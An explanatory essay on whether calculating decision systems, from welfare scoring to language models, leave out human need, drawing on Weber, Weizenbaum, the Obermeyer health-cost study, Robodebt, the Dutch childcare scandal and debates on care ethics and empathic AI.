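# Calculating AI decision systems, human need, and what human review can restore

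## What is the worry about calculating decision systems?

An automated decision system is software that makes, scores or recommends a decision about a person. Welfare agencies use them to work out who is eligible for benefits, judges consult them before releasing or sentencing a defendant, and employers and lenders use them to screen applicants. Some follow rules written by a programmer. Others apply a statistical model fitted to past cases, and the newest use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read and write prose. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), counts both hand-written rules and machine learning as automated decision-making.

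A common complaint about this software is that it may calculate well and still fail to account for what matters to the person whose case it is: how badly off she is, what has just happened to her, and who depends on her. Critics who say this accept that governments have good reasons for buying the software. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that algorithms make some predictions relevant to policy more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. The usual remedy for what the software misses is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's output, or can change it, before it takes effect.

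### The argument in its strongest form

Designers build every optimising system to make some quantity, called its objective, as large or as small as possible. Suppose a city has money for 100 rent grants and receives 400 applications. The designers choose as their objective the number of funded tenants who still have their home a year later. A statistical model takes an application form $x$ and estimates the probability $s(x)$ that the applicant, if given a grant, will still have their home a year later. The expected number of funded tenants who keep their home is the sum of $s(x)$ over the funded applicants, so the software maximises it by funding the 100 applicants with the highest $s(x)$.

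Applicants with identical forms therefore get identical scores, however different their lives are. An entry on the form affects the result only through $s(x)$. If the form records that a man is seriously ill, his illness matters only as far as it predicts whether he will keep the flat. It may well lower his score, since sick tenants lose income, and he then ranks below healthier applicants for whom eviction would be far less dangerous.

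The calculation here is correct, and even a perfectly accurate and unbiased $s(x)$ could produce the same ranking. This makes the argument stronger than the familiar complaint that algorithms make mistakes or carry biases. Need, distress and relationships affect the ranking only if someone includes them, or if they happen to predict what someone did include.

The argument is also conditional, which critics sometimes forget. It describes what happens by default and doesn't show that a system can't take need into account. The city could have told its designers to give extra weight to applicants for whom losing the flat would be worst. How designers come to choose objectives that leave out need is a separate, practical question. The argument applies differently to different kinds of system. A set of fixed rules doesn't maximise anything, though it shares the first property, that the same entries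 always give the same result. A language model can take in a whole letter from the applicant, so $x$ can include many more facts, but researchers have to test whether those facts affect the decision.

### Weber's clerks and Weizenbaum's computer

The worry about calculating decision systems is older than the computer, and the German sociologist Max Weber raised a version of it about offices of clerks and files in *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968). He compared the modern bureaucracy with a machine and said it handles business by calculable rules and "without regard for persons". He thought a bureaucracy comes nearer to its perfect form the more completely it shuts out love, hatred and all other feelings that can't be calculated. He listed the advantages of working this way, including precision, speed and continuity.

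Weber also saw a moral case for this coldness. People who demand equality before the law and protection against arbitrary officials are demanding it, because the older alternative was a lord who did favours for those he liked. But Weber thought it served people without property poorly. They want courts and offices to even out their chances in life, which an office can do only if it loosens its rules and considers the ethical substance of the case. Equal treatment can therefore conflict with attention to circumstances even without software, and the conflict remains when a human official follows the rules to the letter.

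In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in a first interview with a patient. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that Weizenbaum was astounded when admirers hailed it as the foundation for efficient electronic psychotherapy. He responded with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation that a programmer can eventually write down, while choosing comes from judgment, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum drew partly on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, and *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) shows that he quoted her verdict on policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated".

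Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to hand some decisions over to computers, however capable computers become. Unlike most later critics, he did not rest his case on bad results. In a passage quoted in Berry's essay *Judging Computation* (2024), he allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in some judicial and psychiatric cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

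Weizenbaum's *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to the AI pioneer's hostile review of his book, explains his position more clearly than the book's slogans do. Weizenbaum saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he claimed that a computer must acquire its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence remains alien to some human affairs. He also held that treating people as less than whole persons dehumanises them. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lose in exchange. Much of the later debate concerns this disagreement. If only the result matters, McCarthy has a point, and the only remaining question is whether the results are good.

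Weizenbaum's case is incomplete because he describes calculation and its defects at length but hardly describes judgment. Angus, a sympathetic reviewer, finished the book wondering what concept of judgment could support Weizenbaum's argument. Whether judgment requires feeling is a dispute since taken up by care ethics, the school of moral philosophy that starts from attention to particular people. The gap matters in practice because an agency that hires people to supply judgment cannot tell whether they are doing so without an account of what judgment adds.

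### Three omissions

Critics of automated decisions often run three different claims together. Each concerns something left out, and the grant scheme can illustrate all of them.

1. Need is left out of the objective. The ill tenant's form does show how badly off he is, but the quantity that the software maximises gives him no credit for it. The claim is about outcomes: people in need end up worse off than they would under another way of deciding.
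2. Circumstances are left out of the record. Another applicant has large arrears because her former partner took her wages. The form has a box for arrears and none for the reason, so the fact that would change a reasonable person's mind never reaches the decision. A kinder objective would not help her, because $s(x)$ cannot vary with something that $x$ does not contain.
3. Nobody hears the person. A third applicant has ample savings, and the city is right to refuse him. Yet no one listened to him, gave him a reason or stood ready to answer for the refusal. The claim here is that the city wronged him even though the outcome was correct.

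The third can be traced separately to Weizenbaum. In a 1972 passage that Berry quotes, he warned that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it.

Green groups these concerns a little differently. His two main concerns about government algorithms are that they are less accurate and fair than governments hoped, and that rigid rules cannot respond to individual circumstances. He also sees a threat to due process, since people often get no notice of a decision and no real chance to inspect or contest it. His second concern includes the missing record, and his point about due process is close to the missing hearing. But leaving need out of the objective is a separate problem from error and bias. An agency could remove all error and discrimination from the rent model, and the ill tenant would still be near the bottom of the list.

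Different evidence bears on each omission, so it helps to consider them separately. A researcher can find out whether people in need do worse by comparing outcomes, and whether facts went missing by comparing what was true of the applicant with what was in the file. Neither comparison can settle whether an unheard applicant has been wronged, which is partly a moral question and partly a question about what applicants value.

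A sceptic can also deny that the third omission is separate, arguing that a hearing matters because it brings out facts, and that an agency that already had the facts would owe the applicant nothing more. Those who disagree think that people are owed an answer from someone, and that a correct refusal from a machine does not meet that obligation. Even writers sympathetic to this view agree little on how far it extends. Green cites Aziz Huq for the position that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, and Reuben Binns for the position that individual justice needs human judgment where a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis.

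### Discretion and the street-level bureaucrat

People who object to calculation usually want an official who can look at the case instead. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats. They are the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who meet members of the public and apply policy to them one by one. Unlike Weber's ideal clerk, they have discretion, which means they are allowed to depart from the rule or the score when deciding a case. In the rent scheme, an official with discretion could hear why the arrears built up and award the grant anyway.

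Lipsky also saw a problem with this freedom. As Green summarises him, street-level bureaucrats face an "essential paradox": they must treat everyone equally by following the rules and also respond to the individual case, but doing either interferes with the other. An official who can make an exception for the woman with arrears can also make one for an applicant who reminds the official of a nephew, or refuse one to an applicant whose accent the official dislikes. Agencies write rules and buy software partly to prevent this kind of favouritism and prejudice.

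Discretion does not guarantee attention either. The Russell Sage Foundation's page on Lipsky's book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* describes officials who work under huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and inadequate resources. An official with a few minutes for each file may use her discretion to get through them faster. A fair test of automated decisions has to compare them with the decisions of this official, not with those of an unhurried, humane official who has read everything.

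Software also moves discretion to the people who design it. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argue that street-level officials have vanished from some large public agencies, and that system analysts and software designers have become the key actors. Whoever decided that the rent scheme should count tenancies that last beyond a year settled more cases than any housing officer will, without meeting a single applicant.

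### Where a human can stand

"Human in the loop" covers several jobs that have little in common except that one person, the reviewer, has power over individual cases. People who are involved with a system but lack that power do not qualify. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

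| Position | What the person does | Cases the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | Makes the decision, with the system's score or recommendation at hand, as a judge does with a risk score before ruling on release | All |
| Approving each output | Signs off, or changes, a decision that the system has already drafted | All |
| Reviewing selected cases | Takes over cases that the system or the agency picks out; the rest go through automatically | Some, chosen by a flag or a sample |
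| Hearing appeals | Reconsiders a decision after the person affected has complained | Only those whose subjects appeal |

Strictly speaking, only the first three are in the loop, because an appeal usually comes after the decision has taken effect. The first two can also be hard to tell apart. A human who decides with advice is formally the decision-maker, but the EDPS points out that if she accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to an automated one. Some researchers call this quasi-automation. The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, in northern England, who from 2017 had a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the custody decisions, but they frequently followed the tool.

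Each position lets human review recover a different part of what the software left out. An official who approves every output sees everyone's case, but if she sees only the form, she has no more information about the arrears than the model had. Selective review depends on how cases are selected. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should recognise cases that do not fit its criteria, such as income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, or undocumented hardship, and pass them to a human operator. Software can detect conflicting records. Undocumented hardship is harder to detect because nothing in the file marks the case as unusual. An appeal lets the applicant supply the missing fact herself if she knows she can appeal and has the strength to do it, but people in the worst trouble may be the least likely to have either.

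This worry raises two questions. The first is whether automated systems, including current language models, really do leave out need and circumstances, and whether they do so more than the overworked officials they replace. The second is whether human review fixes the problem. For that, a reviewer has to learn what the system missed, have the authority to act on it, and then override the output by reaching a different decision. Reviewers also have to override the system for the right people, since they can depart from a score out of prejudice as easily as out of sympathy. Lawmakers have mostly taken for granted that human review works. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and he concluded that they rest on an assumption nobody had properly examined, that people are able to do the overseeing.

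## How does an optimising system come to leave out need?

A system can ignore need without anyone deciding that it should. Designers first choose an objective, then a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about. Next they choose which facts the software will receive about each person, and finally a threshold, the score at which someone gets help or loses it. Need can be left out at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on the step.

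### Three households and one housing place

In an invented example, a city has one supported housing place and three households that want it. A model estimates each household's chance of becoming homeless again within a year, with and without the place.

| Household | Chance without the place | Chance with the place | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| B | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
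| C | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

Household C has the same record as B, but its members are fleeing violence, and the city's form has no field for that. No official has spoken to any of the three households.

If we consider only A and B for now, and the designers' objective is to minimise the expected number of returns to homelessness, the system picks B. The expected total for the two households is 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 if A gets the place and 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 if B gets it. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off household picks A.

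One rule ranks households by severity of need, which is how badly off they are now and is roughly measured by their chance of homelessness without help. The other ranks them by expected benefit, which is how much the model predicts the place would improve their outcome. A has the greater need, and B would gain more. Caseworkers in housing offices face this kind of choice, and researchers have asked language models to rank households in the same position.

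B is also a household at risk, and giving the place to A means giving up a larger improvement for B. Reasonable people disagree about which household should get the place. The fair complaint against the minimising system is that it gives no weight to A's greater need, just as the rent scheme gives none to the ill tenant's.

Designers could give A that credit by multiplying each household's reduction by a weight $w$ that rises with severity. A then gets the place if $10\,w_A > 25\,w_B$, that is, if a point of risk removed from A counts for more than 2.5 times as much as a point removed from B. Software can easily apply the weights, but choosing them is hard because it takes a moral judgment that past data cannot supply. A team that minimises total returns without discussing weights has still chosen equal ones, $w_A = w_B$.

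### Cost as a proxy for illness

The city in the example also can't follow every household for a year, so the system's designers might count returns to the city's shelters instead. A family that ends up sleeping in a car would then count as a success. A proxy failed in this way in a well-documented case from American health care.

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing time and appointment slots. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used commercial algorithm. By industry estimates, health systems applied similar tools to roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders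 rarely see, and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict her total medical spending in the next. It did this well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, the score at which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

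Predicting cost accurately produced this gap because Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Untreated illness generates no bill, and the researchers point to obstacles that keep poorer patients from using care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination in the clinic. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

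Predicting cost made sense because the programme existed partly to save money, and sick people do cost more on average. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it too measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. To find out how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was less accurate at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total cost model's group.

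Doctors could have corrected for the scores, because the hospital asked them to consider enrolling any patient above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but this may overstate their effect, because its statistical test found no significant difference between 19.2% and 18.3% (P = 0.83).

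The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the patients' data or the training method, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes this as a first step and a wider rollout only as a goal.

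Even after the repair, the model doesn't identify which patients the programme would help most. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, which let them make a prediction instead of answering the harder question of what effect the programme would have. The study accepted this assumption for its purposes. A model that predicts illness finds the sickest patients, but some of them may be like household A in the housing example, in great need and hard to help. The study can't show how many.

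### Facts that never reach the model

Household C is like the rent applicant whose form had no box for the reason behind her arrears. No choice of objective or proxy can separate household C from household B. If the system ranks them equal first, the city has to break the tie by drawing lots or by date of application, neither of which takes the violence into account.

The usual accuracy checks won't reveal the problem. Suppose that a tenth of the households with this record are fleeing violence and face an 85% chance of becoming homeless again without help, while the rest face 35%. The average is $0.1 \times 85 + 0.9 \times 35 = 40$, which matches the model's figure. An auditor who followed a thousand such households would find about 400 returns and pass the model as well calibrated, even though its estimate for C is 45 points too low.

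Reasons are especially easy to lose from a record. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi argue that quantification removes detail that an algorithm can't process, and that this can remove essential information too. They repeat Solove's earlier remark that compilations of data "capture the brute facts of what we do without the reasons". C's file, for example, might show that the family left its last home mid-tenancy but not why.

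Solove and Matsumi also argue that even when a decision-maker has both kinds of information, the factors with numbers attached tend to crowd out the rest. Once a court has a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, lawyers can argue about whether the score is accurate. The moral question of how much that risk should count in the sentence, which the score can't settle, gets less attention. Similarly, an agency that automates a decision may come to favour whichever of its aims the software can serve.

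Solove and Matsumi's further claim, that machines can't make the value judgments such decisions require, is harder to assess. Their example is college admissions, where a good committee is mostly consistent but makes exceptions for special cases, and they say machines struggle when told to be inconsistent. That fairly describes a scoring formula, but it less clearly describes a language model, which can read about the special case. Quantification also doesn't require a computer. One of their main examples of its distortions is a magazine's ranking of law schools, which an editor could work out on paper.

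### One threshold for everyone

Scores have no effect until someone sets a cut-off. The hospital's cut-offs determined who got a doctor's attention as well as who got help, because the software referred nobody who scored below the 55th percentile.

A threshold can also hide an assumption about harm. Imagine a benefits office that suspends a payment when a model's estimate of the probability of fraud, $p$, is high enough. Suspending an honest claimant does harm $H$, and continuing to pay a dishonest one loses an amount $L$. Suspension has the lower expected cost when

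$$(1-p)\,H < p\,L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+L}.$$

If wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly continuing one are equally bad, the threshold for suspension should be 50%. For a claimant with children and no savings, wrongful suspension might be nine times as bad as the loss to the office, and the threshold should then be 90%. An office that applies 50% to everyone will stop her payment at a score of 60%, although by its own reasoning it should keep paying. A single threshold treats the harm of a mistake as the same for every claimant, even though the office may have records of her savings and children.

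### What each repair can reach

A better objective can correct the omission that affects household A, because the city already has the facts about how severe A's need is and only has to give them weight. The same is true for the claimant with no savings, if the office has a record of her savings.

For Household C, the system needs information it doesn't have. The city could add a field for domestic violence, which would help if the family saw the question and felt safe answering it. But designers can only add fields for troubles they foresee, and the next family may have one that nobody foresaw. Even when the system records violence, it will still treat B and C alike if its objective gives violence no weight.

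Neither adding the missing fact nor reweighting the objective gives anyone a hearing. The city could learn about the violence from a police database and give C the place without speaking to the family. It could reweight the objective, choose A, and send B and C a refusal that no official has read. A conversation with a caseworker might provide both the missing fact and the hearing.

### Distance from the people affected

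People made most of the choices described so far, and few of them would refuse household C in person. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (2023), offer moral distance as an explanation, the idea that people behave less ethically towards those they don't see. They distinguish two forms. Proximity distance is separation in space, time or culture, as when a designer chooses an objective years before a family applies. Bureaucratic distance comes from hierarchy, from processes so complex that each worker handles only a small part, and from "principlism", a blind attachment to rules.

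They discuss Amazon's use of software to rate delivery drivers and dismiss them by email. A manager who had driven the same routes might know why a van ran late, and would have to speak to the driver before firing him. When the whole process is automated, nobody at the company can learn about a driver's circumstances. To remedy this, they propose care ethics as a guide for the people who design and deploy such systems.

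The paper's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't measure whether officials or designers treat people worse when software separates them from those people. Distance also has benefits, since a caseworker who never meets the applicants can't favour the charming ones. It's also unclear from the paper how much of the problem is due to AI, because hierarchy, divided labour and attachment to rules are features of any large office, and Weber described them before offices had computers.

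### Are the rules to blame, or the machines?

A sceptic can go further and say that the coldness comes from rules, whether a person or a machine applies them. Welfare payment scandals in Australia and the Netherlands help to test this.

Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The department took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging credits her with $500 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported earning nothing, so she appears to owe money. The software only did division and did not optimise anything, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* observed that the scheme was not technically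 an AI system.

In its overview, which barnoldlaw reprints in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme describes earlier reviews of about 20,000 files a year, in which officers checked the file, contacted the recipient and asked employers. Under Robodebt, the department acted on tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Extracts from the Commission's report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, show that the burden moved to recipients, who received an income figure and had to supply details to contradict it. The figure might not cover the same period they had worked. If they didn't supply the details, the system automatically raised a debt, potentially with a 10% penalty.

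From July 2015 to November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, 2023). In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

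Robodebt failed mainly because the department had stopped collecting the fortnightly earnings that determined whether a debt existed. The lawyer in IDM took the report's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop, but a reviewer who saw only the averaged figure would have had no better grounds than the software for rejecting the debt. Officers in earlier years could find the error because they made enquiries and had legal powers to question employers. According to APSC's *Part A*, the scheme even began with a stage called the "Manual Compliance Intervention program", and the online version came later.

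Politics also came before the software, as Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had put the scheme forward as a budget measure. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) cites the Royal Commission's account of a political culture in which people saw him as a "welfare cop". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff record circumstances that make it hard for a person to respond to a compliance check, that vulnerable recipients get more face-to-face support, and that vulnerability flags on their files no longer expire automatically.

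The Dutch childcare benefits scandal gives the sceptic better evidence. The tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance towards the cost of childcare and checked their entitlement afterwards. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, officials treated her as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the full allowance for the year. In an invented example, a mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of her own contribution would owe the whole €10,000. Real demands ran to tens of thousands of euros.

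The authority also used a risk-scoring model to help select applications for checking, but officials demanded the repayments and judges upheld them. A Dutch parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament, ministers, the tax authority and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month.

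Unlike household C, some of these parents could appeal and put their circumstances before a judge, who could see that the missing sum was small and the repayment ruinous. The appeals made no difference, because the all-or-nothing rule gave those facts no weight. These parents were closer to household A, whose need was on file but given no weight. This case is more worrying than Robodebt for anyone who hopes that a human reviewer will restore attention to need, because humans were involved at every stage and applied the rule for years.

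So the sceptic is largely right about where the coldness came from, but automation still made a difference in Australia. Officers who telephone employers can handle only a limited number of files, and removing that work let the department pursue far more people on far weaker evidence. Coded rules are also harder to soften in an individual case. *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, from iTnews, quotes the Commission calling the Robodebt system "extremely rigid", because the rules stayed in place until a person changed them. Dutch judges had more freedom. In October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law and allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had not changed the law, so the court could have adopted the milder reading years earlier.

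## Does noticing need require emotion?

The Dutch judges who for years upheld ruinous repayments could see the families' circumstances and presumably had ordinary human feelings. Having emotions is therefore not enough to make an official act on need. In his account of judgment, Weizenbaum left open whether a person or a machine can act on need without emotion.

People mean at least three things by noticing need. An official can recognize that a woman is badly off, as a doctor might from a chart. He can be moved by her situation to act differently. Or he can have a caring relationship with her, in which she matters to him in particular. Emotion might be necessary for one of these and irrelevant to another, but writers on both sides often argue for a conclusion about one and then apply it to all three.

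### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

The best-known evidence that good decisions need emotion comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. According to *The role of emotion in decision-making*, such damage disrupts the normal processing of emotional signals but spares most basic cognitive abilities. *Opening the “Black Box”* describes a patient known as EVR, who had a tumour in this region removed at 35. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, went bankrupt, divorced twice and could spend hours choosing a restaurant. When psychologists gave him social problems on paper, he could list sensible responses and predict their consequences. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio calls him Elliot and reports that at the end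 of one such session, Elliot said he "still wouldn't know what to do".

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, the brain reproduces some of the bodily feeling from similar past experiences, and this feeling marks the option as promising or dangerous. Without these markers, a patient can list options and their consequences, but no option stands out.

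His group tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Two of its four decks pay $100 a card but carry penalties that leave the player $250 down after ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 up. Healthy players drift towards the $50 decks, while the patients keep returning to the $100 ones. For *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the group measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, in 7 patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people. *The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension* notes that most people's skin conductance rises before a risky choice, even before they explicitly know that it is risky. The patients did not show this rise.

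Psychologists dispute whether healthy players of the Iowa Gambling Task choose well before they know why. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned players in more detail and found that they could report the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. That leaves less for an unconscious gut feeling to explain. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), replied that this experiment included no patients and did not measure skin conductance. They added that their hypothesis concerns how people get from knowing the better choice to making it, a step in which emotion would still play a role.

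Even if Damasio is right, his evidence supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. EVR mismanaged his own life, and the card game did not test whether he could tell that a stranger was in distress. According to the 1996 paper, these patients may realise the consequences of their actions and still fail to act accordingly, so their trouble seems to come after detection. The finding is also about human brains, which may need a feeling to get from a prediction to a choice. The rent software doesn't need one, because its designers already specified that the highest scores get the grants.

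### Attention as a moral skill

Care ethics offers a different argument for emotion. It begins with the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982), in which two eleven-year-olds consider whether a man, Heinz, should steal a drug to save his dying wife when he can't afford to buy it. Jake thought he should, since a life is worth more than property, and he called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy worried that Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife with nobody to look after her, and she wanted him to talk to the druggist. Amy's answer scored below Jake's on the standard scale of moral development. Gilligan argued that Amy was attending to who depended on whom and what would happen to them afterwards, which the scale did not measure.

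The philosopher Nel Noddings tied noticing need closely to feeling. In *Caring* (1984), she describes a carer who becomes engrossed in another person, takes in what that person feels, and finds her energy shifting towards that person's aims. The political scientist Joan Tronto was warier of treating care as a feeling. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she describes it as a practice with four parts: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for it, competence in meeting it, and responsiveness to how the person receives the help.

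Tronto's version is much easier for a public office to use. Nobody can be engrossed in each of 400 rent applicants, and Noddings herself thought the obligation to care ended where no real relationship was possible. But an agency can organise and check all four of Tronto's parts. Attentiveness, for example, depends on whether a housing officer asks why the arrears built up, not on how warm-hearted the officer is.

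In her essay "Equity and Mercy" (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies a similar kind of attention to judging. She starts from Aristotle's idea of equity, which is that lawmakers have to write in general terms, so a good judge corrects the law in cases they did not foresee. She takes the idea of mercy from the Roman Stoic Seneca. A merciful judge finds someone at fault, considers how he came to act as he did, and leans towards leniency. Nussbaum compares this judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a character's life from that character's point of view. In the rent scheme, an equitable official would accept that the woman owes the arrears and then ask how she came to owe them.

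The comparison seems to favour emotion, because readers usually care about the characters they follow. Seneca, however, separated mercy from pity, which he considered a weakness, and held that the wise man helps people who weep without weeping himself. Nussbaum gives sympathy a larger role. On either view, a merciful judge needs to know the person's story and be free to act on it. The Dutch judges knew the stories of the people before them, but until 2019 they thought the law did not let them act on what they knew.

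### Is empathic AI impossible, immoral or both?

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI in medicine is "impossible, immoral, or both". It distinguishes cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) from emotional empathy (resonating with it) and motivational empathy (being moved to help). The paper allows that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, but it compares a system with only that kind of empathy to psychopathic patients, who read other people's emotions well and feel no remorse.

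Their argument for "impossible" runs roughly as follows.

1. Patients do better when they sense a clinician's empathy as it happens. They disclose more of their history, follow treatment more often and cope better with bad news.
2. Empathy of this kind is attention to one particular patient, guided by the shifts in her emotions and motivated by an intention to help her.
3. An AI system can't have that motivation. It can only apply rules and inferences to her data, so if its response helps her, it does so by accident.
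4. An AI system therefore can't provide the empathy that produces these benefits.

The argument for "immoral" concerns machines that imitate empathy. If a patient with dementia believes that a machine cares about her, someone has deceived her. Montemayor and colleagues don't expect the same clinical benefits for a competent patient who knows she is talking to a machine, though they say researchers still need to test this. They accept that software could help people reflect on their feelings, like a smart journal. But they oppose calling it empathy, because health systems under financial pressure could then lower what patients expect from staff.

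The argument for "impossible" depends on the third premise, not on consciousness. Although the paper initially bases empathy on biological experience, it later denies that the person giving empathy needs any particular felt quality of experience. In a footnote, it rests the argument on motivation and on attention directed at the other person, and adds that the argument would therefore apply even to an artificially conscious machine.

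This argument relies heavily on the claim that a machine can help only by accident, which is poorly supported. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but it doesn't wake a family by accident, because people designed and tested it to do that. Montemayor and colleagues could reply that the designers' intention is not directed at this particular patient. That is true, but they would then have to show why her recovery depends on an intention directed at her, since their first premise concerns what she perceives.

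Other writers on health care dispute the definition in the second premise. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), the objection that AI can't feel applies a stronger standard than health care typically does, because empathy there usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* takes a middle position. It grants that current AI neither shares feelings nor is moved to help, and concludes that AI's expressions of shared feeling are untruthful but may still do some good.

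Montemayor and colleagues also limit their argument to patient care. They exempt diagnosis and the allocation of resources, where they see enormous potential for AI. *Why care resists coding* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes care as an embodied, emotional practice between people who are both vulnerable, but it mainly objects to AI that replaces contact with patients, and it treats AI that assists an accountable clinician as potentially compatible with good care. Choosing which household gets a housing place is closer to allocating resources than to sitting with someone after a cancer diagnosis.

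### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that feeling what other people feel is often a bad guide to helping them. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares empathy to a spotlight because it favours people who are near, attractive or similar to the person feeling it. It is also insensitive to numbers, since nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one. And anyone who can tell a sad story can direct it, including politicians who want voters to support a war. Bloom prefers what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about people's welfare without having to share their pain, and using reason to work out what would help. He doesn't reject emotion altogether, and he agrees that a person has to care about others before reasoning about their welfare will lead to action.

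One of his examples closely resembles a housing queue. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995), students heard an interview with Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a charity's waiting list. They could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. They never heard from those children. About three-quarters of the students asked to imagine Sheri's feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

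Bloom has since applied the point to machines. *In praise of empathic AI*, which he wrote with Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, argues that AI can simulate empathy without human biases and that its expressions of empathy could improve human welfare. The paper also acknowledges serious pitfalls.

Sceptics about empathy also cite the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a particular person than to equally needy people known only as a number. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested a very weak version of it. In the laboratory, people were more willing to compensate someone for losing money if the loser had already been chosen at random than if the choice was about to be made. They learned nothing personal about the loser in either case. In a field study, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already selected the family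 that would benefit.

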